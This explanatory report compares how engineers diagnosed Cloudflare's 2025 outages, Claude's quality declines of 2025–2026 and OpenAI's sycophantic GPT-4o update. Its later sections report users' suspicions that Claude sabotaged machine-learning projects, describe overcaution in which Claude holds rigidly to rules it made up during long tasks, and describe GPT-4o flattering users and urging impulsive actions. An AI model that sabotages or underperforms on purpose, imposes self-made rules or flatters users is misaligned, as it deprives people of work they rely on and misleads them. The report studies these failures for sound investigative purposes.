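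A new file was bad if the query ran on a part of the cluster that already had the new permissions, and good otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again when a bad one did. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's network-monitoring service, describes how the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed at 11:45. Prince calls such recoveries "very unusual behavior for an internal error". Broken software usually stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas an attacker can stop and start. Once every part of the cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

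Then Cloudflare's status page went down. The company hosts this page entirely outside its own network so that customers can read it during an outage. Some engineers took its failure as a sign that an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

They also had a particular attacker in mind, a botnet called Aisuru. A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices under one group's control, and Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reported that this one had doubled in four weeks to about 500,000 machines. Less than two weeks before the outage, Prince had told KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, that the botnet was attacking one of Cloudflare's services. During the outage he wrote in the company's chat room, "I worry this is the big botnet flexing", as Brodkin (2025) reports in *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. His worry was reasonable, as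 later that quarter the same botnet attacked Cloudflare's customers and infrastructure with a record 31.4 terabits per second, according to PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment*.

The team first suspected Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on. It was responding slowly and returning errors, so from 11:32 they tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. These are sensible measures for an overloaded service, but Workers KV was failing because its requests passed through the crashing proxy.

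Two other effects made the fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare's debugging tools automatically attach extra information to every unexpected error, and with so many errors they used enough processor time to slow the network's responses. Engineers would expect a flood of traffic to do the same. Customers on the older version of the proxy got no errors, but every visitor to their sites received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people. An engineer counting errors would have thought these sites were healthy, and complaints about blocked visitors would have seemed like a separate problem.

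The crash left a message in the software's output, but the line Prince quotes gives only the thread's name and reports that unwrap had met an error, without mentioning the feature file or the limit. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), from a blog on software failures, points out that an explicit limit at least produces a better message than running out of memory would. A programmer in a Hacker News discussion, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 post mortem* (2025), argued that a descriptive message would have made the fault easy to diagnose but would not have prevented it. That seems right, since a message such as "feature file exceeds 200 entries" would have been very unlikely to make engineers suspect a botnet.

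### Two hours to find the cause

Prince writes that the failures started at 11:20, but his timeline puts the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28. ThousandEyes saw them from about 11:30. The delays below are measured from 11:28; measuring from 11:20 would add eight minutes to each.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change | 23 minutes before |
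| 11:28 | First errors on customer traffic | 0 |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem | 3 min |
| 11:35 | The team opens an incident call | 7 min |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and the login service Access switch to an older proxy | 1 h 37 min |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger | 2 h 9 min |
| 14:24 | The team stops new files and confirms that an old one works | 2 h 56 min |
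| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network | 3 h 2 min |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal | 5 h 38 min |

Cloudflare's later plan gives the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining how the company counted.

By this timeline, finding the cause took 129 of the 182 minutes before the main repair, or about 71%. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion asked why the team had not started by undoing recent changes. Prince answered, "Because we initially thought it was an attack." So the wrong explanation delayed the team, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much, because his timeline covers the work on Workers KV but not when the team ruled out an attack.

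The switch at 13:05 may also have helped the team diagnose the fault. Workers KV's errors fell when it stopped using the newer proxy, which suggested that the fault was in the proxy and not in the storage service. Half an hour later, the team had identified the file. Prince does not say whether the switch led them to it.

The outage continued after the team found the cause, because they had no ready way to insert a good file into the distribution queue and then had to restart software on a great many machines to clear out the bad one. Cloudflare's own security systems also kept some staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems had failed along with the network. The recovery created a new symptom when, from 14:40 to 15:30, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard where customers manage their settings.

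Customers also had to decide whether to wait or to route their traffic around Cloudflare. ThousandEyes saw the first of them leave at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the fault. The social network X left at about 13:40 and became reachable again, although the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Leaving also removed Cloudflare's protection against malicious traffic, which would have been a serious drawback if the cause had been an attack. Many customers could not leave, and those who were not already logged in to the dashboard could not change their settings there.

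### How two symptoms can outweigh a good first guess

The odds formula from the first section helps to show why competent engineers might have believed in an attack. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody measured them. Suppose that nine in ten failures of this kind have an internal cause, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of an internal fault. The repeated recoveries then seem five times as likely under an attack, and the failure of a separately hosted status page seems ten times as likely. If the two symptoms are independent, the odds become

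$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{9}{50}.$$

The probability of an internal fault is then 9 / 59, or about 15%. An engineer who initially favored the right explanation and calculated correctly would conclude that it was unlikely. If the engineer had started with lower odds of 3 to 1 in favor of an internal fault because of the recent botnet attacks, the probability would be under 6%.

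The weakest number in this calculation is the likelihood ratio for the status page's failure. Prince called the failure a coincidence in his report, but in the Hacker News discussion he said that the company did not know the cause and suspected a surge in visitors. If so, the outage may have brought the page down because people and automated programs rushed to check it. Any large outage would have that effect, whatever its cause, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1. The odds in favour of an internal fault would then be 9 to 5, a probability of 64%.

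The timing of the recoveries was also a clue. A file that a program rebuilds every five minutes can change the state of the network only on a five-minute cycle. If an attacker's timing had nothing to do with that cycle, each change would fall in the expected minute by chance one time in five. The first change would set the expected minute. Three more matches would then favour an internal fault by 125 to 1, which would turn odds of 9 to 50 for an internal fault into 22.5 to 1, or about 96%. Real data would have been messier, because servers did not all load a file at the same moment. Someone would also have had to think of looking for a five-minute cycle before the failure became constant and the clue disappeared.

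Measuring from outside Cloudflare, ThousandEyes found no unusual delay or data loss on the routes to Cloudflare's servers, only errors from the servers themselves. This is good evidence against an attack that floods the network with traffic, but weaker evidence against one that overloads servers with requests that take a lot of computing to process.

Surfing Complexity observes that engineers ask "Is it DDOS?" after almost any surprising surge of errors, and that experienced engineers often diagnose faults quickly by recognising a pattern from recent incidents. In November, the recent incidents were attacks, so this habit led the engineers towards the wrong cause.

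### A kill switch causes the next outage

Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, add more global kill switches for features, stop error reports from exhausting the system's resources, and review how each part of the proxy fails. Commenters on Hacker News noticed that his list left out gradual rollout of configuration files. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* called it surprising that the list also omitted feedback paths, and recommended STPA, a method of hazard analysis based on Leveson's STAMP.

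One commenter also worried about the kill switches, imagining a bug that "transforms disabling a feature into disabling an entire system". Something very close to this happened on 5 December, seventeen days after the outage.

To protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare's engineers gradually rolled out a change that increased how much of each request the firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch, which used a configuration system that reached every server within seconds.

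They followed the standard procedure for the kill switch. They had used it before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so it returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years. The newer proxy, which had crashed in November, did not have it.

The failure affected customers with about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, but it lasted only 25 minutes:

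| | 18 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| First errors to automatic detection | 3 min | 3 min |
| Detection to main repair | 2 h 59 min | 22 min |

Cloudflare's monitoring detected both outages equally fast, so the difference lay in diagnosis and repair. In December the errors reached their full extent a minute after a single change and stayed at that level. The error message included a file, a line number and the name of the missing object. The repair was also easier, because the engineers only had to reverse the change. The system was at least as tightly coupled as in November, but the signals were much less ambiguous.

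Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) warns against treating two large outages in under three weeks as a sign of decline. If 12 independent accidents fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 1 in 18,600, so clusters are normal. But in both of these outages, Cloudflare sent a configuration change to its whole network without testing it on a small part first. The company said that its planned improvements would probably have reduced the damage in December, but it had not finished them.

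### What Cloudflare has changed since

Cloudflare prioritised the repair programme over all other work and reported its completion in spring 2026. The Cloudflare report describes a new system, Snapstone, that brings canary releases and automatic rollback to configuration changes. Gradual release should also make diagnosis easier, since engineers can compare servers that have a change with servers that do not. Some defences will reach customers more slowly, but Cloudflare judged that it rarely needs near-instant changes.

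If the proxy now receives a feature file it cannot read, it should keep using the previous one or, if there is none, let traffic through without the bot check. Either response would have kept customers' websites running in November. But visitors will see no sign of a fault when the bot detector is using an old file or not working at all, so the engineers will depend more on their own alarms to detect it.

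The company also created backup ways for staff to reach 18 essential services in an emergency, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. New mandatory coding rules ban unwrap from nearly all production code, and AI reviewers flag violations. In August, Cloudflare (2026) announced a rebuilt status page that sends notifications independently of the company's own infrastructure.

These changes address the known causes of both outages, but the evidence that they work comes mostly from Cloudflare. Smaller failures have continued. On 20 February 2026, before the programme ended, some customers who bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare lost their routes to the internet. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) reports that a problem with security certificates came back in June within days of its repair. Cloudflare's list of outages up to October 2026 includes none as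 large as November's. But the company had previously gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, so ten months without another would have been likely even without the repairs.

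## Claude's quality declines of 2025 and 2026: overlapping faults and scattered complaints

Cloudflare's outages produced error pages, which its monitoring could count. When the quality of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, declined in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026, users still got answers, but some were worse. Each time, Anthropic took weeks to work out why and found three separate causes.

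Anthropic's engineers can diagnose a fault much faster when it produces errors. On 27 November 2026, requests to the Fable 5.2 model began to fail. In its status updates, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), the company announced at 10:34 UTC that it had identified the cause and at 10:40 that it had deployed a fix.

Nearly everything outsiders know about the causes of the two quality declines comes from Anthropic's own postmortems, engineering reports on what failed and why. The company published the first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 17 September 2025.

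### Three faults in three weeks

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's API (the interface that lets programs send requests) or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic aims for the same quality of answers on all of them.

The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its routing system started sending some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to those servers, which gave worse answers for reasons Anthropic does not explain. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16%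 during one hour on 31 August.

The other two faults began within a day or so of each other:

| Fault | Began | Models | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Rollback by 2 September |
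| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a notice in which Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests between 25 and 28 August. The company blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs a trained model, and said it had reversed the rollout. The dates and models match the corrupted-output fault. If it was the same fault, engineers removed it from Opus 4.1 about five days earlier than from Sonnet 4.

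### A workaround that hid a second fault

The compiler fault is the clearest example of masking in either episode. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, discards the improbable ones and picks at random from the rest. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on TPUs the most probable token occasionally disappeared when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround for this case.

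In August 2025 they found that rounding was a cause. Claude calculates probabilities in a 16-bit number format. The compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, was converting some steps to a more precise 32-bit format because the chip runs them faster that way. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4018, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4023. If one step sets a cutoff at 0.4023 and another compares the unrounded 0.4018 with it, the token falls below the cutoff and the model discards it.

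On 26 August the engineers deployed code that removed the rounding mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. But a second fault could produce the same symptom. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method should have made mistakes only among the least probable tokens. Instead, it returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The workaround had also been masking this fault, so removing it exposed users to the errors.

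The engineers had diagnosed the first fault correctly and had a short program that reproduced it. The program proved that the rounding mismatch could make a token disappear, but it did not rule out other causes. The workaround suppressed the symptom whatever the cause, so while it was in place, nobody could tell how many causes there were.

Engineers could have removed the workaround on a few servers first and compared the chosen tokens with an exact calculation. But the fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so turning on a tool to look for it might have made it vanish. When engineers ran the code on ordinary processors, it gave correct results.

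*Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, an article on the software news site InfoQ, reports an outside criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who remarks on an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code). The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic's test for the compiler fault only printed its results for a person to judge, and a program can easily compare an approximate answer with an exact one. An automatic comparison would still have missed the fault unless it ran on TPUs with one of the batch sizes that triggered it.

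The engineers rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Users then reported problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and the engineers rolled that model back eight days later. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too. Undoing it was sensible, as closing the block valve at Three Mile Island would have been, because it was easy and did not require the right diagnosis. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, after finding that the exact method had become much faster since they rejected it.

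### Why the complaints conflicted

Three users could have given different but accurate accounts of Claude in the last week of August. One might have seen Thai script in the middle of an English answer, another might have found that Claude had become worse at programming, and a third might have noticed nothing.

The misrouting alone was uneven enough to cause disagreement. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. If a system routes each request independently and misroutes 0.8% of them, a person who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered someone,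 it was likely to answer that person's next messages too. Some users therefore got many bad answers in a row while others got none.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not connect them with the load-balancing change, which looked routine. If they had undone the change, complaints would have fallen, and they might have blamed load balancing for a routing fault that was more than three weeks old. The share of misrouted requests would have returned to about 0.8%, its level in early August, when nobody had managed to distinguish the resulting complaints from the usual ones.

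Anthropic also limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users' privacy, but it kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to study.

Anthropic's announcements added some confusion. On 9 September, it said in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found and resolved two faults. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by one of them. According to the postmortem, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September. Someone who got poor answers on 10 September could have read that the fault was resolved while it was still affecting them.

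### How large a test would have needed to be

Anthropic runs evaluations, makes spot checks and tries changes on small canary groups before and after it releases them, but none of this revealed the decline. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still complete a test task after choosing a bad token. Another is that a fault in a small share of requests barely changes an average score.

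A standard formula gives the number of answers engineers would need to grade to detect a drop:

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here n is the number of answers in each of two groups, such as those from before and after a change. The normal score is p, and d is the drop in the average score. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

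Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose that Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right, and 50% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average falls by 0.8% of 30 points, or 0.24 points, so d is 0.0024:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 7.84}{0.0024^2} \approx 436{,}000$$

With 16% of requests affected, the average falls by 4.8 points and n is about 1,090. This share is 20 times as large as in early August, and because the formula squares the drop, the test can be 1/400 the size. An evaluation of any practical size would therefore probably have missed the fault in early August, but one of ordinary size could have caught it at the end of the month.

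This assumes that the test questions go through the same routing as users' requests. If an evaluation never runs on the affected servers, d is zero and no number of answers is enough to detect the fault. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and gave the load-balancing error as an example of what this should catch.

Engineers who suspected the long-context servers could have tested them directly. A few dozen answers from each kind of server would have been enough to detect the full 30-point drop. Because of the sticky routing, some users were unknowingly running something close to this experiment. A programmer stuck on a wrong server could have noticed the decline within an afternoon, even while the average across all users hardly changed. User feedback is biased in other ways, but here it was more sensitive than the evaluations.

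### Spring 2026: three changes to Claude Code

The second decline affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced it to three changes in the software around the models. The models and the API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that at medium effort the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

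In this case, Anthropic's evaluations did measure a loss of quality, but Anthropic decided it was worth accepting, a decision it later called "the wrong tradeoff". InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) is therefore not quite right to count this among three problems that the evaluations failed to catch.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume, but a bug in it discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

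The third change was an instruction to be brief. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a limit to its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The model was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction than without it. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

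By the formula above, detecting a drop of three points from 80% takes about 2,800 answers per group, so a small evaluation could easily have missed it. False alarms are also possible. With twenty independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how large they were. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same drop appeared in two models. Removing one sentence from a prompt also does little harm, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

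### One bug, two complaints

The bug of 26 March produced two complaints that seemed unrelated. Some users said that Claude had become forgetful, and others said that they were reaching their usage limits too soon.

Whenever a user sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic keeps a processed copy, called a cache, to avoid processing all of it again. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company fully processes only what has changed and bills the reused part at a special rate. It deletes the copy after a period of inactivity, so the first message after a long break is expensive. The engineers wanted to make that message cheaper by having Claude Code remove the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, then go back to keeping everything.

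Instead, it removed the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning behind its current step. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had chosen those edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

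Removing the reasoning also changed the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched it and Anthropic's servers had to process the text again. Suppose a conversation is 200,000 tokens long, each message adds 2,000, and a cached token counts a tenth as much as a new one. A message should then use the equivalent of 22,000 new tokens, but without the cache it uses 202,000, about nine times as many.

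Anthropic believes that this explains the complaints about usage limits, but does not claim to have proved it. Those complaints also had an obvious rival explanation, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported for Fortune that the company had introduced stricter limits at peak hours. Anyone sorting users' complaints by symptom would have seen one problem with the model's intelligence and another with billing, but sorting them by whether the session had ever been idle for an hour would have put both in the same group.

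Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce. One was a message queuing experiment that Anthropic ran only internally. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers failed to see it even when they tested the version that customers used. Unlike the workaround of December 2024, which had hidden a fault from everyone, the queuing experiment interfered only for the people looking for the bug. The engineers took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause.

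The display change also makes the damage hard to estimate. If it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, many customers must have avoided it too. Anthropic does not say how many sessions the bug affected, so readers of the postmortem cannot tell how much of the decline the bug caused.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) counted 11 on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. A test that starts a new session and finishes in a few minutes would miss a bug that appears when a programmer returns to a session after lunch.

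Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, since Anthropic already knew there was a bug to find and does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

### Did the 2025 remedies reach the layer that failed in 2026?

Mostly they did not, because the second decline began in a different part of the system:

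| | August–September 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the causes were | Servers and the software that runs the models | Claude Code, the product around the models |
| Causes | Three bugs | A deliberate trade-off, a bug and an instruction with an unexpected cost |
| What masked a fault | An old workaround | An internal experiment and a display change |
| First cause to postmortem | 43 days | 50 days |

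In 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating feedback. The evaluations may have helped in 2026. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the software running the models were unaffected, which ruled out the whole layer that had failed the year before. It does not say whether the new evaluations made this possible.

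But an evaluation that sends a fresh question to the API could not have caught any of the 2026 faults, because it does not use Claude Code's default effort setting or system prompt and does not include an hour-long pause mid-session. The tools for investigating feedback could have helped find faults in any layer of the system. Yet Anthropic again reported that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and again credited users with the reports that let it find the causes.

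Anthropic's remedies of April 2026 fit the newer failures. More staff will use the exact version customers have, which should make it less likely that an internal experiment hides a bug. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic was already using small canary groups in 2025, so the promise of gradual rollouts implies that it had not applied the same caution to these product changes.

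Both lists of remedies focus on the part of the system that had just failed. Leveson's approach starts from the condition that operators need to maintain, which would lead to a broader test. Here, the condition is that users get good answers, and the most direct way to check is to use the product as they do, including in long sessions with breaks.

### The users' case against Anthropic

Critics complained that Anthropic was slow to admit the decline and that it may have been saving computing power at its customers' expense.

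The most detailed evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. She found that Claude had moved from reading files before changing them to editing straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that the number of times Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day afterwards.

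Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the update changed only what users saw. He wrote that transcripts saved on users' computers no longer contained the reasoning, which had probably distorted her analysis. If he was right, the missing text was ambiguous, because hiding the reasoning would leave the same gap as reducing it. Her counts of what Claude did are better evidence because they don't depend on seeing the reasoning.

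Cherny also said that the lower default effort and adaptive thinking could each have reduced the amount of reasoning. Adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, lets the model decide how long to reason. In another reply, he examined five transcripts from a user whose requests had all used high effort. The turns in which Claude had made up facts, such as a software version number, contained no reasoning, and Cherny suspected adaptive thinking. Anthropic did not include adaptive thinking among the three causes in the postmortem or explain why it had ruled it out. Adaptive thinking may have done little harm, but Laurenzo's data showed a decline beginning in late February, before any of the three changes, so the postmortem probably does not explain everything she saw.

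According to Anthropic, none of the three changes was active between 11 and 15 April, yet Fortune reported widespread complaints on 14 April. Many of these were about earlier weeks, and some users may not have installed the repaired version, so the complaints are only weak evidence of another cause.

Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". In a LeadDev article, Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, welcomed the postmortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic told Fortune that it had documented the technical causes in full. It also acknowledged that growing demand had stretched its infrastructure.

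Many users suspected that the shortage of computing power was the real reason for the declines. After both, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is easy to believe of the 2025 bugs, since the company had nothing to gain from errors such as Thai characters in English answers. The lower effort setting is harder to reconcile with the denial, because the setting reduced the amount of computing per task and Anthropic knew that it also reduced quality slightly. But the company announced the change in a dialog box, let Claude Code users reverse it, and gave reasons that concerned users' interests, such as shorter waits. Those reasons could be true even if Anthropic also wanted to save computing power, and nothing it has published settles how much that motive mattered.

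### What outsiders could check

In 2025, customers could see only the answers, not which server had produced them or what share of requests was misrouted. The compiler fault was an exception, because Anthropic gave the Google engineers who had developed the approximate method a program that reproduced the fault.

Claude Code gives outsiders more to examine, since it keeps session files on the user's computer and users can check how well the cache is working. But these checks can mislead too. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found brevity instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Anthropic had removed word limits, while the user quoted other phrases, such as "short and concise", so both accounts may be accurate. The user also wrote a script to counteract five unwanted behaviors of the model and got better results. InfoQ takes this as confirmation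 of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script changed five things at once, so the improvement is weak evidence about any one of them.

Independent measurements were mostly too coarse to detect small declines. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. The success rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant in one day's results, and by 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks. The brevity instruction lasted four days, or 200 tasks, for which the threshold would be about 7 points, so a drop of 3 points would have gone unnoticed.

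Fortune cited the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This is a small difference between two models, so it is not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. This would be strong evidence if others could repeat the measurement, but the Fortune article does not describe the method.

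Users also pointed out, as Anthropic had not, that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only in its detailed logs. A programmer working with Claude directly may notice a poor result and correct it. But one commenter quoted by InfoQ observed that in an automated pipeline, the drop in quality may not become visible until three tasks later, when an engineer is likely to investigate the wrong step.

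### Suspicions of sabotage in November 2026

The next wave of complaints was as much about Claude's motives as about its quality. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces it to a post on X on 24 November that accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. A developer called Astropulse then compared two models he had trained, one under Claude's supervision for 24,000 steps and one under Google's Gemini Neon for only 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

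Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied on X that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Levytam (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that he did admit Anthropic had put undisclosed safeguards on some AI research in the original Fable 5 and removed them in June. Arbus said they had lasted two days. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up its own rules"), he also said that Fable 5.2 does limit some research abilities that could greatly speed up AI development. He attributed some of the other complaints to overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made up during a long task.

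A badly trained model could therefore result from an ordinary mistake, overcaution, a deliberate limit on research ability, or sabotage. Astropulse's comparison cannot separate these causes, because he had only one project from each assistant and the assistants may have made different choices. Some users asked Claude for an explanation and got a confession. The software founder Drew Breunig, cited by RBC-Ukraine, objects that these confessions prove nothing, because a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right.

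A better test would be to give each assistant the same research task many times, along with equally difficult tasks unrelated to AI. If Claude did worse only on the AI research, that would be evidence against ordinary mistakes as the explanation and, to a lesser extent, against overcaution, which Arbus said also occurs in other kinds of work. The test would not distinguish a limit on Claude's research ability from sabotage. To tell those apart, an investigator would need to know how Anthropic had trained Claude and what restrictions it applied when serving the model.

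## GPT-4o, April 2025: favourable metrics for a worse model

Claude's faults barely changed Anthropic's evaluation scores. OpenAI had a stranger problem in April 2025, when the users who tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, preferred the updated model even though it was worse.

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the failure, adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with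 more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so the model was worse by the company's own standard even if many people enjoyed it.

### How OpenAI trained and reviewed the update

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. They start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to sample requests, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

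The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict which button a user would press and used its predictions as a reward.

The engineers made many versions of the update and reviewed them in four ways:

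| Check | What it covered | Could it reveal flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of tests | Not directly, because none of them tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Yes, but it produced no score |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Only by accident |
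| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Only if users disliked it |

An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. A version known internally as HH did best. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

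### How harmless changes can add up

Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased it in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

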